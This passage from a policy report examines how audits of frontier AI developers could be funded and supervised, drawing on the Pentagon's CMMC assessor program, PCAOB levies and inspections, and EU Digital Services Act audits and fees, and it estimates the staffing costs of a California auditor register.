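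The risk is that public examiners depend on politicians. A president who sees AI companies as important to the stock market could cut the examiners' budget or tell them to focus on something harmless. An evaluator with several sources of money is harder to silence. CAISI's current $15 million a year also would not cover an AAL-2 audit of eight developers every six months, which would cost the government about $18 million.

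It would make sense to use different arrangements for different kinds of audit work. Developers can pay for routine checks of records, because a second competent auditor could repeat the checks and catch a dishonest auditor. Pooled funding suits judgments about whether a model is dangerous, which are harder to check and easier to bias. Government examiners could handle anything that involves classified information.

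Many of the organizations proposing these designs have an interest in them. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to undergo the audits they support, though this would be less trouble for them than for a new competitor. They may also prefer one federal system they helped shape over several state systems shaped by others. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. But it also had an interest, because it had considered itself qualified for the certifying role in California's first draft.

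The proposals may still be right, and a company that knows what its evaluators couldn't see may have the best ideas for fixing the problem. A better test is whether a company supports rules that reduce its own control. Anthropic's support for pooled or government funding counts in its favor. A developer that supports mandatory audits but insists on choosing the auditor and editing the report deserves more suspicion.

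## Accrediting assessors: the US defense cybersecurity program

Someone still has to check that auditors are competent, whoever pays them. The US Defense Department has spent more than six years building a profession of accredited security assessors for its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program that checks whether contractors protect sensitive information. The Department started with no assessors and relied on private firms to supply them, as a state would probably have to do for AI. It suspended the outside assessments in July 2026, four months before they were due to become mandatory.

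The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, buys from about 200,000 companies. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, traces the program to 2019, when the Department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently following security rules they had already accepted.

### From a contract to a certificate

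Suppose a machine shop with 40 employees wants to make pump parts for the Navy. The drawings are "controlled unclassified information", which isn't secret but still needs protection. Officials decide which of three CMMC levels the contract requires:

- At Level 1, a company checks itself every year against 15 basic requirements.
- Level 2 has 110 requirements and, for defense-related information like these drawings, was meant to include an outside assessment every three years.
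- Level 3 adds another 24 requirements, and government assessors do the work.

The shop needs Level 2, so it picks an approved assessment firm from an online marketplace and pays the firm's fee. The firm assigns at least three certified assessors, who check the shop against 320 objectives that break down the 110 requirements. One requirement is that users prove their identity in more than one way when they log in, which an assessor can check by watching an employee log in. If the shop passes, the firm issues a certificate, and the shop must confirm every year that it still complies.

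A company that disputes its assessment result can appeal to the assessment firm and then to The Cyber AB, the private non-profit that serves as the program's accreditation body. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) pointed out that the program's rule contains no further right of appeal to the Department. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the Department may review the accreditation body's decisions, but the company can't require a review. The Department must investigate signs that a certified company doesn't deserve its certificate, and it can send its own assessors to check.

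### Who approves the assessors

The Cyber AB approves the assessment firms. Each firm's own computer systems must first pass a Level 2 assessment by government staff, which is sensible because the firm will hold records of its clients' weaknesses.

A separate organization certifies individuals. Candidates first become certified professionals, which allows them to help on an assessment. They can then become certified assessors. To lead a team, an assessor needs five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing, as well as a recognized qualification. Approved training companies teach the courses, using materials written by approved publishers.

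Three international standards apply to these bodies, as the eCFR sets out.

| Standard | Who must follow it | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | The accreditation body | Act impartially, employ competent staff, recheck accredited firms, and don't sell the services it accredits |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Assessment firms | Inspect impartially, use competent inspectors and documented methods, and handle complaints and appeals |
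| ISO/IEC 17024 | The body that certifies individuals | Examine candidates fairly, test the skills the job needs, and recertify people at intervals |

The program's rule in the eCFR adds its own requirements, including that assessment firms review the quality of every assessment and observe how the team behaves as part of that review.

A new profession has nobody qualified to teach or examine its first recruits, so CMMC let people start before the system was complete. According to the eCFR, the accreditation body must have a plan and schedule for meeting ISO/IEC 17011. Firms can work under an "authorization" before full accreditation, and the first instructors were provisional. An accreditation scheme for AI auditors would need similar interim arrangements, and it should tell buyers which auditors were working under them.

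### Almost seven years to a suspended deadline

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Congress orders a security framework for defense companies |
| 2020 | The Department creates CMMC and signs a contract with the accreditation body |
| November 2021 | The Department announces a simpler version after complaints about cost and complexity |
| December 2024 | The program's main rule takes effect, clearing the way for voluntary outside assessments |
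| November 2025 | The Department begins adding CMMC requirements to contracts, mainly self-assessments |
| July 2026 | The Department suspends mandatory outside assessments |
| November 2026 | Mandatory outside assessments would have begun |

Most of the delay came from redesigning the program and then spending years writing the rules, rather than from training the assessors. The accreditation body, The Cyber AB (2026), calls this period a three-year pause. Illinois has allowed only 18 months between signing its audit law and starting the audits, although it has avoided most of this work by not requiring accreditation.

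The Department suspended the assessments because it believed CMMC imposed "significant and often prohibitive burdens" on contractors, especially small ones, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). Officials can now require no more than self-assessments in new contracts, and must amend existing contracts that require more, according to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*. The Department can still do some checks itself, and contractors must still meet the underlying security requirements.

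A task force then reviewed the program. Its instructions included evaluating alternatives to outside assessment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. The Department received more than 1,100 responses from industry, and over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The responses are good evidence that contractors found the program burdensome, but little evidence of whether outside assessments improve security. The task force had outlined several reforms by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the suspension was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on November 18.

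The suspension hurts firms that spent money to become assessors on the government's promise of a market. The Cyber AB warns that its assessors and trainers could not survive another long wait for new rules.

Some demand remains, however. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which 78% of contractors were still working toward certification or already had it. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells assessments, so it has an interest in this result. But a plausible reason for the result is that large contractors can require certificates from their suppliers even when the government doesn't. Only 11% of subcontractors said their main contractors had paused their requirements. Frontier developers have no equivalent customer to require audits, so suspending an AI audit law would probably leave auditors with much less work.

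### 242 assessments a year for each firm

About 80,000 contractors need Level 2 certification (Smith, 2026, *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*). In August 2026, The Cyber AB counted more than 110 assessment firms and more than 1,100 certified assessors. Certificates last three years, so 80,000 contractors would need about 26,700 assessments a year, or about 242 per firm.

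Each assessment needs three assessors, so the average assessor would have to work on 73 a year, or about one every three working days. If an assessment took two weeks of each assessor's time, the program would need about 3,500 assessors, more than three times as many as it has. Assessment firms have certified about 2,000 contractors since early 2025, or roughly 1,300 a year, which is a twentieth of the full annual load.

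The Department planned to build up to the full load gradually. Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024), a security company's summary of the program's rule, lists official projections of 135 outside assessments in the first year, 673 in the second, 2,252 in the third and 4,452 in the fourth. Even the fourth-year figure is only 40 assessments for each of today's assessment firms. But the projections seem to cover only medium and large companies, and about three-quarters of defense companies are small.

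In May, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported complaints of long waits and high prices. GAO had already criticized the Department for never assessing the risk of having too few assessors. Officials replied that the supply of assessors was outside their control and that they could waive the requirement for some contracts. GAO answered that waivers wouldn't fix the shortage and that too many could undermine the program. The Department accepted GAO's recommendation to identify such risks and plan for them.

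GAO had the better argument, because the Department controls some of the causes of the shortage. In December 2025, 14 firms applying to become assessors were waiting for government staff to check their systems, and another 14 had passed that check but were waiting for the accreditation body, the Cyber AB, to authorize them. Individual assessors also need a government background investigation, which takes several months. The Cyber AB wants to replace that investigation with a commercial check and cut the minimum team from three assessors to two. On the assumptions above, the smaller teams would reduce the number of assessors needed from 3,500 to about 2,300.

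The number of assessors has risen by about three-quarters in eight months, from 633 in December 2025. At that rate, it would pass 3,500 around the start of 2028. The Cyber AB had expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028. That was reasonable before the suspension, but people are less likely to train for work that the government may never require.

The Department's own staff needed training too. Program officials thought about 113,000 defense purchasing staff would benefit from taking an introductory course on CMMC within a year of the program's start. By September 2025, two months before the start, 267 had completed it. An AI audit law would involve far fewer officials, but some would still have to learn to read the audit reports.

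### What contractors pay

The Department's official estimates, announced in 2021, range from $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type of assessment. The highest figure is presumably for an assessment by an outside firm. Spread over three years, it comes to about $39,000 a year.

Critics cite much larger sums. The US Small Business Administration puts the cost of compliance at close to $600,000 for some businesses. The head of a five-person company told Congress he had been quoted just under $200,000, or about $40,000 per employee, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The quote covered preparing for the assessment, fixing any problems and the assessor's fee.

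Much of this money goes on security that contractors already had to have, as the Cyber AB points out. It argues that changes to the assessments could save contractors a meaningful amount but wouldn't drastically reduce their total costs. It is right to separate the cost of security from the cost of assessment, but a small company has to pay for both. Before CMMC, a company could also claim to meet the requirements without spending the money, which an outside assessor makes much harder.

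An AI audit could cause the same argument. If Larkfield's auditor found that the company had never built a safeguard it had promised, Larkfield might blame the audit for the cost of building it. An estimate of what an audit law costs should leave that expense out.

The congressional witnesses also complained that officials mark too much information as sensitive, which forces companies to protect entire systems because of a few documents. The task force reportedly concluded that clearer marking would do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

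### Conflicts of interest

The main argument for outside assessment is that companies are bad at judging themselves. The Cyber AB had to meet the same 110 requirements as its assessment firms, and it admits that its own self-assessments lacked rigor. It explains that IT staff who report a weakness to their managers may appear to be reporting their own poor work. The Cyber AB has an interest in making this argument because it depends on outside assessments for its existence, but the inspector general's 2019 findings support the argument.

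Outside assessors also have conflicts of interest. The contractor chooses and pays the assessment firm, as developers will in Illinois. Certified professionals can both advise contractors on how to pass and join assessment teams, so a person might assess a system she helped design. The impartiality requirement in ISO/IEC 17020 should prevent this, and a certified assessor must make the final decisions. The accreditation body also enforces a code of professional conduct.

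The accreditation body works under a "no-cost" contract, so the Department doesn't pay it and it has to find money elsewhere. If it relies on fees from the firms it approves, it has a reason to approve more of them. The rule therefore requires it to show the Department its plans for raising revenue, and the Department can investigate alleged conflicts of interest.

Until recently, a subsidiary of The Cyber AB also ran the training and certification of individual assessors. In December 2025, The Cyber AB announced that it was handing this job to ISACA, a professional association. The change was sensible because an accreditor that profits from training people has less reason to criticize the training. A state that creates an accreditor for AI auditors should separate accreditation from the training and certification of individuals from the start.

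### What would work for frontier AI

Much of the CMMC structure would transfer to AI audits. An accreditor for AI auditors could follow ISO/IEC 17011, and firms that check a developer's records could follow ISO/IEC 17020. Evaluators who test models might fit better under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, which requires them to show that their methods work. Appeals could go to the audit firm and then to the accreditor, as in CMMC, although that process would be fairer if a company could take a serious dispute to someone outside the program.

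The security check on assessment firms would be especially worth copying for AI auditors, which may hold developers' secrets as well as their own confidential test questions. The theft of METR's access key shows that even a leading evaluator can have weak security. About 80% of CMMC assessment firms are small businesses, and all of them have passed the check, which suggests that small evaluators could afford it too.

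CMMC assessors check companies against a fixed list of requirements, so two competent assessors should usually agree on whether a company has met it. No such list exists for deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release, so one would have to be written. An accreditor could still start with compliance audits, in which the auditor can use the developer's own framework as the list wherever the developer's commitments are precise.

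Even a fixed list is hard to keep current. CMMC still uses the 2020 version of the requirements, although the government published a new one in May 2024. Once the Department adopts the new version, updating the training and exams could take up to a year. AI tests can become useless much faster than that, so an exam for AI auditors should require candidates to design and criticize tests rather than recall particular ones.

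CMMC also discourages contractors from improving their certified systems, because any significant change requires them to pay for a complete new assessment. The Cyber AB proposes smaller "delta" assessments that would cover only the change. Frontier AI would need delta assessments from the beginning. If Larkfield made an important change every month and each one required a new AAL-2 audit at $1.13 million, it would pay about $13.6 million a year.

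The small number of developers makes it harder to train auditors. A CMMC assessor can gain experience at dozens of similar companies, but the central estimate for Illinois is eight developers, each with different systems. CMMC requires its team leaders to have three years of assessment or audit experience. If an accreditor required three years of experience auditing frontier developers, almost nobody would qualify by 2028. The accreditor would have to count experience from other fields, such as computer security or biology, and train people on practice cases.

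AI auditors also need more sensitive access. The Cyber AB argues that background investigations are excessive because most assessors will probably never see the information that contractors are protecting. AI auditors may have to read training records or examine the model itself, so the case for investigating their backgrounds is stronger. But a delay of several months would be a serious problem in such a small field, where auditing eight developers might need only 19 people. An accreditor could reduce the delay by starting the checks while candidates are still in training.

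The 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 limits the use of AI in inspections. The Cyber AB says AI tools can't be the sole authority for a certificate and people must remain responsible for the conclusions. An accredited auditor who relied on AI as heavily as METR did at OpenAI would need a rule on how much of the AI's work a person has to check.

Money may be the biggest difference. If 26,700 CMMC assessments a year each cost the Department's highest estimate, contractors would spend about $3.1 billion a year, roughly 350 times the $9 million for AAL-2 audits of eight frontier developers. If an accreditation system cost $5 million a year to run, that would be less than $200 for each CMMC assessment but $625,000 for each of the eight AI audits, more than half the price of the audit. Adding frontier AI to an existing accreditation body's work would probably be cheaper than creating a new body, since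 the existing one would already have offices, an appeals process and staff who know the standards. It would still have to hire people who understand frontier models.

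## Supervision paid for by a levy: financial audit and the EU's Digital Services Act

The Cyber AB may come to depend on fees from the firms it approves. A levy on the audited companies avoids that dependence. The United States has used a levy to fund the supervision of financial auditors for more than twenty years, and the European Commission has charged the largest online platforms for their own supervision since 2023. In both systems the levy funds only the supervisor, and the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor.

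### How the PCAOB supervises an audit firm

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB registers accounting firms, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026). The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget.

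Suppose an accounting firm called Harcote audits 60 listed companies. It must first register with the PCAOB, and it must follow the PCAOB's standards. The PCAOB must inspect Harcote at least once every three years. If Harcote had more than 100 listed clients, the PCAOB would inspect it every year.

The inspectors pick a few of Harcote's audits, mostly ones that look risky and some at random, and examine parts of each. Harcote then gets a draft report and has 30 days to object, after which the board may change the findings. Harcote has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review the final version before the public sees it, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026).

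Part I.A of the report lists the audits in which Harcote signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the clients' accounts may still have been correct. The report's criticisms of Harcote's quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year, which gives it a strong reason to fix them. For serious misconduct, the PCAOB can fine Harcote or revoke its registration.

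California's register of AI auditors has no routine inspections, which are most of what the PCAOB does. In 2025, PCAOB staff inspected 143 firms and examined parts of 780 audits of public companies (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). Including audits of broker-dealers (firms that trade securities), the totals were more than 200 firms and 880 audits, according to Accounting Today.

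### What this costs and who pays

The PCAOB has a budget of $362.1 million for 2026. Its board has approved $350 million for 2027, but the SEC had not yet approved that budget as of late November, according to Umesh (2026) in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* puts its staff at 864 in December 2025, with 817 expected a year later.

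About three-quarters of the 2026 budget, $272.9 million, is for personnel, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. That is roughly $330,000 per employee. Accounting Today reports that more than half of personnel spending goes to registration and inspections. If the share is half and inspectors again review about 880 audits, each review costs at least $155,000 in staff. An AI supervisor with the same costs would spend about half as much checking a records-only audit as the $300,000 the developer paid for it. The comparison is rough because a multinational bank's accounts are much bigger than an AI company's safety records.

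The levy for 2026 is $306 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and broker-dealers $25.7 million. The law divides the companies' part by market value:

company's fee = $280.3 million × (company's average market value ÷ total market value of all paying companies)

Suppose the companies that pay the levy are worth $60 trillion in total. A company worth $10 billion accounts for one six-thousandth of that, so it pays about $46,700. A company worth $3 trillion accounts for 5% and pays about $14 million. The smallest listed companies pay nothing.

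Thousands of companies share the cost of funding the PCAOB, so very few have a reason to dispute it, and none can leave the PCAOB short of money by refusing to pay. The audit firms it inspects don't fund it. With registration fees like those planned in California, the supervisor would get most of its income from those it supervises.

The levy also means the PCAOB does not have to ask Congress for money each year. Peirce (2023), then an SEC commissioner, saw this as a weakness because only the SEC checks the budget. She said the PCAOB's four-page justification for a $385 million request left many questions unanswered. Her complaint is fair, since a supervisor that can bill others for its costs has little reason to keep them low. But the SEC's control has proved very strong. In January 2026 it cut the levy by 18.4% (SEC, 2026), and its chairman, Paul Atkins, said the fee "functions as a tax".

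### Better audits or gentler inspectors

The PCAOB measures audit quality mainly by the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. Jha gives this share for each type of firm.

| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Six US firms in global networks (includes the Big Four) | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
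| Other US firms, inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

The record is worse for brokerages. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they chose to review in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Inspectors look for trouble when choosing which audits to review, so these percentages don't describe audits in general.

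The Big Four's 8% rate is suspiciously good. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% and then 5%. An analysis on the CLS Blue Sky Blog calculates that the Big Four's latest improvement had about a 1 in 14,000 probability of occurring by chance, and doubts that all four firms transformed their work in the same year. It suggests that the board, or less probably the SEC, may have removed findings after the firms objected. The four reports' dates span nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date.

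The post describes this as speculation about a secret process. The odds hold only if inspectors chose audits the same way each year, so a change in selection could explain some of the fall. The smaller US firms inspected every year improved even more, from 52% to 18%, which would be odd if officials were protecting only the biggest and most influential firms. It is harder to rule out that officials softened findings for all firms, though the rate for foreign firms in global networks rose slightly. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, a serious defect in a system meant to show them whom to trust. A supervisor of AI auditors could avoid it by publishing how many draft findings its board removed and why.

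### A supervisor under new management

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members.

Enforcement fell sharply during the leadership turnover. The PCAOB completed 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, 31 of them before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. The PCAOB and SEC together imposed $17.9 million in penalties on auditors that year, 66% less than in 2024, and 93% of the money came from outside the United States, according to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026).

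The new board has kept all four functions but wants to use them differently. In its plan for 2026 to 2030, it promises to detect bad audits faster and to focus enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. It has also asked for comments on inspections that concentrate more on a firm's quality controls (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026). In August it planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026), but in November the PCAOB proposed a permanent program for inspecting audits of broker-dealers.

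Waiting for damage before acting would be a terrible rule for supervising AI auditors. If Pellworth, the invented biology laboratory, approved Larkfield's bioweapons safeguards without testing them, a supervisor should act long before anyone was hurt. Waiting may be tolerable in accounting, where investors can recover some of their losses in court.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

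The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is closer to the AI laws than financial audit is, because its auditors examine how a technology company handles risks to the public. The audits cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must assess the risks its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable measures against them.

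Under Article 37, each platform also has to undergo and pay for an independent audit at least once a year, by an auditor it chooses. The auditor may not have sold the platform related consulting services in the previous 12 months, may not have audited it for more than ten years in a row and may not take a fee that depends on the result. The platform has to give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

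The auditor gives an opinion on whether the platform complied, which can be positive, positive with comments or negative. In the last two cases, the auditor has to recommend fixes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It may redact the public copy, but the Commission gets the full text, whereas Illinois officials have no explicit right to see the full text of audits in their state.

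In its 2020 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that these audits would cost each platform about €55,000 to €545,000 a year. Even the top of that range is about half the $1.13 million estimated above for an AAL-2 audit of an AI developer. The Commission made its estimate before writing detailed rules for the audits, so the figures are weak evidence of what platforms now pay.

The first reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting firms did most of the audits, and they generally relied on ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking almost any claim except those about past accounts. It covers how to plan the work and gather evidence, but not what counts as a good defense against illegal content. Auditors and platforms therefore had to settle on benchmarks for vague words such as "reasonable" and "effective", so two platforms with equally good safeguards could get different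 opinions. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were probably the ones readers cared about most.

The DSA requires the Commission to support voluntary standards for these audits, but the audit requirement took effect before the standards were in place. The same will probably happen in Illinois.

### The Commission's separate fee

Besides paying its auditor, each platform pays the Commission a yearly supervisory fee. The Commission divides the estimated cost of supervising all the platforms among them according to their average monthly users in the EU. The fee is capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, though news reports often describe that percentage as the fee itself, as InnovationAus' *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* does. Meta expected to pay €11 million for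 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). That was below its cap of nearly $20 million, based on the roughly $39 billion it had earned the year before.

The ceiling matters for companies with small profits or none. Suppose supervision costs €20 million and there are three platforms:

| Platform | EU users | Net income | Share by users | Ceiling | Final fee |
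|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 million | €50 billion | €8 million | €25 million | €14 million |
| B | 150 million | €12 billion | €6 million | €6 million | €6 million |
| C | 150 million | Loss | €6 million | €0 | €0 |

C pays nothing because it made a loss. B is already at its ceiling, so A has to cover all of C's €6 million, which raises A's share of the bill to 70% even though it has only 40% of the users.

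Meta and TikTok complained about this when they sued over their first fees, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. In September 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but on a narrower point (Court of Justice of the European Union, *the General Court annuls the Commission’s decisions setting the supervisory fee*, 2025). The Commission had set out its user-counting method in the decisions that billed each company. The court held that such a basic part of the fee formula belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and national governments can block.

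The companies got no refund. The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay. It kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after its judgments became final, so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

Illinois could face a similar case, because its Act doesn't define the "pro rata share" that each developer owes. The Illinois agency would be wise to adopt a formula by regulation before it first bills developers.

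### When a public body should do the audit itself

The PCAOB and the Commission both leave the yearly audit to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to assess when that is sensible. Seven cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, securities products and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The other two are financial audit and the supervision of large online platforms.

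They divided an audit into three steps, which are developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Government does all three to a large extent when it certifies aircraft. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Across the nine regimes, the state tended to do more when a market had few companies and when four other conditions held:

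- a mistake could badly hurt people outside the company
- the risks were poorly understood
- checking the company's claims was expensive
- the auditor needed very sensitive information.

A frontier developer meets all of these. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies participate directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check a company's governance and security, and run tests that need only ordinary customer access.

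Publicly appointed auditors are a compromise in which officials keep a pool of private firms and assign one to each company according to the firm's expertise. This suits work where independence is vital but the government lacks the skills, which describes much of AI testing today. Private auditors chosen by the developer fit best where the stakes are lower and there are too many audits for officials to do. The stakes might be lower for a check of Larkfield's paperwork, but eight developers are few enough for officials to audit.

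The study describes who does the auditing in each regime but doesn't measure whether the audits work. Governments may have taken over aircraft certification for historical reasons rather than because doing so produces safer aircraft. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effect of one condition from that of another.

Stein and colleagues' staffing estimate also looks high. They suggest that a public body in the United States or EU might need hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety, though they admit that an industry's size may be a poor guide to how many audits it needs. Under the assumptions used earlier, AAL-2 audits of eight developers would take 19 full-time auditors. Hundreds of employees would make sense if officials examined every important release or kept permanent teams inside each company.

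### Whether a levy cures the conflict of interest

A levy makes the supervisor independent of the auditor, but the auditor still isn't independent of the company that hires her. Whether she resists pressure to be lenient depends on how likely the supervisor is to catch her giving in and on the consequences if it does.

Suppose Pellworth earns $300,000 a year from auditing Larkfield and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. An honest but damaging report puts $1.5 million of income at risk. If the supervisor inspects one audit in ten and always recognizes a dishonest one, the penalty has to exceed $15 million before Pellworth can expect to lose money by being dishonest. A laboratory with 12 staff could never pay that. If the supervisor inspects every audit, any penalty above $1.5 million is enough, and losing the right to audit would probably cost Pellworth about that much.

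Because the AI audit market is so small, a supervisor could review all eight audits each year, whereas the PCAOB has to sample. At the PCAOB's staff cost of roughly $155,000 per review, this would cost about $1.2 million a year. The supervisor would still need reviewers who can recognize a poor test of a model, because penalties can't deter mistakes that nobody can spot.

US law also limits the conflict from the company's side. A committee of directors independent of management hires the financial auditor, so the executives who prepared the accounts can't simply fire her. An AI developer could copy this, but it would work less well. Directors answer to shareholders, who are the people a financial audit protects. An AI safety audit protects the public, and Larkfield's shareholders might be quite happy with a lenient auditor and an early release.

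A stronger remedy would be a compulsory version of the pooled fund described earlier. The levy would also pay the auditor, and the developer couldn't choose who did the audit.

### A levy with eight payers

Suppose a supervisor needs $2 million a year from eight developers. Two are technology groups worth $3 trillion each, five are worth $500 billion each, and the eighth, Larkfield, is worth $20 billion. The last row of the table assumes that loss-making developers are exempt, as they are under the EU's ceiling, and that only the two technology groups are profitable.

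| Formula | Each giant | Each of the five | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| By market value | $704,000 | $117,000 | $4,700 |
| By market value, loss-makers exempt | $1 million | $0 | $0 |

The third formula is a poor fit for AI. A developer that spends everything it earns on computing can report a loss and pay nothing, even if it trains the most dangerous model. Its profitable rivals then pay for its supervision. Market value is also an awkward basis for a levy, because a private developer has no daily share price and most of a large company's value may come from advertising or chips.

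Equal shares are crude but affordable. If Larkfield's revenue were $500 million, the Illinois threshold, its $250,000 share would be 0.05% of that revenue. Charging by revenue from AI would be fairer, but the supervisor would have to check how each group separates AI revenue from other revenue in its accounts.

Under any of these formulas, a single company would have far more power over the supervisor than any company has over the PCAOB. If one developer stopped paying while it fought the bill in court, the supervisor would lose an eighth of its income under equal shares, about a third if fees were based on market value and the developer was one of the largest companies, and half under the third formula. The law could require payment while a case is pending and let the supervisor hold a year's budget in reserve. Building up a $2 million reserve over four years would add $62,500 a year to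 each equal share.

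## What coordinating auditors would cost a state agency

The supervisor in the levy example had an assumed budget of $2 million a year. The amount a state agency would need depends mostly on how closely it checks auditors. On the assumptions below, GovOps would need three people to keep a basic list of auditors, and twelve, plus outside specialists, to inspect finished audits. The staff costs come from California's fiscal analyses, but the workloads are guesses.

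### What a state post costs

The closest match to supervising AI auditors is a proposal in AB 84, a 2025 bill on school accountability, under which the State Controller would have reviewed the quality of the accounting firms that audit schools. The Controller's office wanted $1.6 million a year for 7.5 more staff, or about $213,000 each, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 84 (Muratsuchi)* (2025). The staff would also have certified accountants' training hours, checked the arithmetic in extra schedules and updated the state's guide to school audits. The work is similar, but the Controller was adding to an existing program and could recruit from a large supply of accountants.

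SB 833, another 2025 bill, would have required human oversight of the AI that state agencies use in critical infrastructure. The Department of Technology expected to need three positions, at a total cost of $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year afterward, according to the California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *SB 833 (McNerney)* (2025). Each position would average $600,000 in the first year and $500,000 a year afterward.

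Those sums also pay for a tracking system, training, certification and reaccreditation. At the Controller's rate, the three employees would cost about $640,000, leaving $1.16 million for everything else in the first year and $860,000 in later years. The committee doesn't itemize these other expenses, but most must be recurring rather than for building software, because the total falls by only $300,000 after the first year.

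GovOps's request for a new Office of Civil Rights is more useful because it separates staff from other costs. The California Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5's *Agenda* (2026) lists $2,271,000 for pay and benefits for ten staff, $560,000 for operating expenses and $750,000 for contractors. The yearly cost then falls to about $2.8 million, presumably because most of the contract work ends. The same agenda includes the California Privacy Protection Agency's request for six enforcement posts, paid for partly by the state's data broker registry fund.

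| Program | Posts | Yearly cost after the first year | Cost per post | What the money covers besides pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Controller, AB 84 | 7.5 | $1.6 million | $213,000 | Nothing listed |
| Privacy agency, enforcement | 6 | $1.5 million | $250,000 | Nothing listed |
| GovOps, Office of Civil Rights | 10 | $2.8 million | $281,000 | Operating expenses |
| Education inspector general, AB 84 | 45 | $13.5 million | $300,000 | Nothing listed, and the office would share existing HR, IT and legal services |
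| Office of Emergency Services, SB 833 | 6 | $2.6 million | $433,000 | Software, AI security monitoring and private training |
| Department of Technology, SB 833 | 3 | $1.5 million | $500,000 | Tracking system, training and certification |

GovOps estimated that the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That would pay for about 23 to 47 people at $213,000 each, or 18 to 36 at the Office of Civil Rights' rate. The estimate must cover more than staff, though, because the Senate Appropriations Committee lists platform development and maintenance among the costs. If $2 million of the lower figure went to systems and contractors, the remaining $3 million would pay for 14 people at $213,000 each.

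### Three versions of the job

The estimate assumes that in an ordinary year:

- 100 registered auditors carry out 500 covered audits, and each of eight frontier developers has one more
- GovOps handles ten IVO files, counting new applications and full rechecks of existing IVOs
- people send in ten complaints, and two auditors contest their removal
- a state employee costs $213,000 and works 46 weeks
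- an outside specialist costs $7,700 a week, as in the earlier examples.

In the first version, GovOps keeps only a list. A staff member spends a day checking that each auditor's entry is complete, then publishes it. Staff also store complaints and pass serious ones to other agencies. This is close to the minimum that AB 1405 requires.

In the second version, GovOps also designates IVOs based on documents. When Pellworth, the invented biology laboratory, applies to become an IVO, staff spend five weeks reviewing its application and two more checking its funding and its employees' ties to developers. An outside biologist spends two weeks judging whether its tests measure anything useful. GovOps also investigates complaints itself, which takes three weeks each, and spends six weeks on each contested removal.

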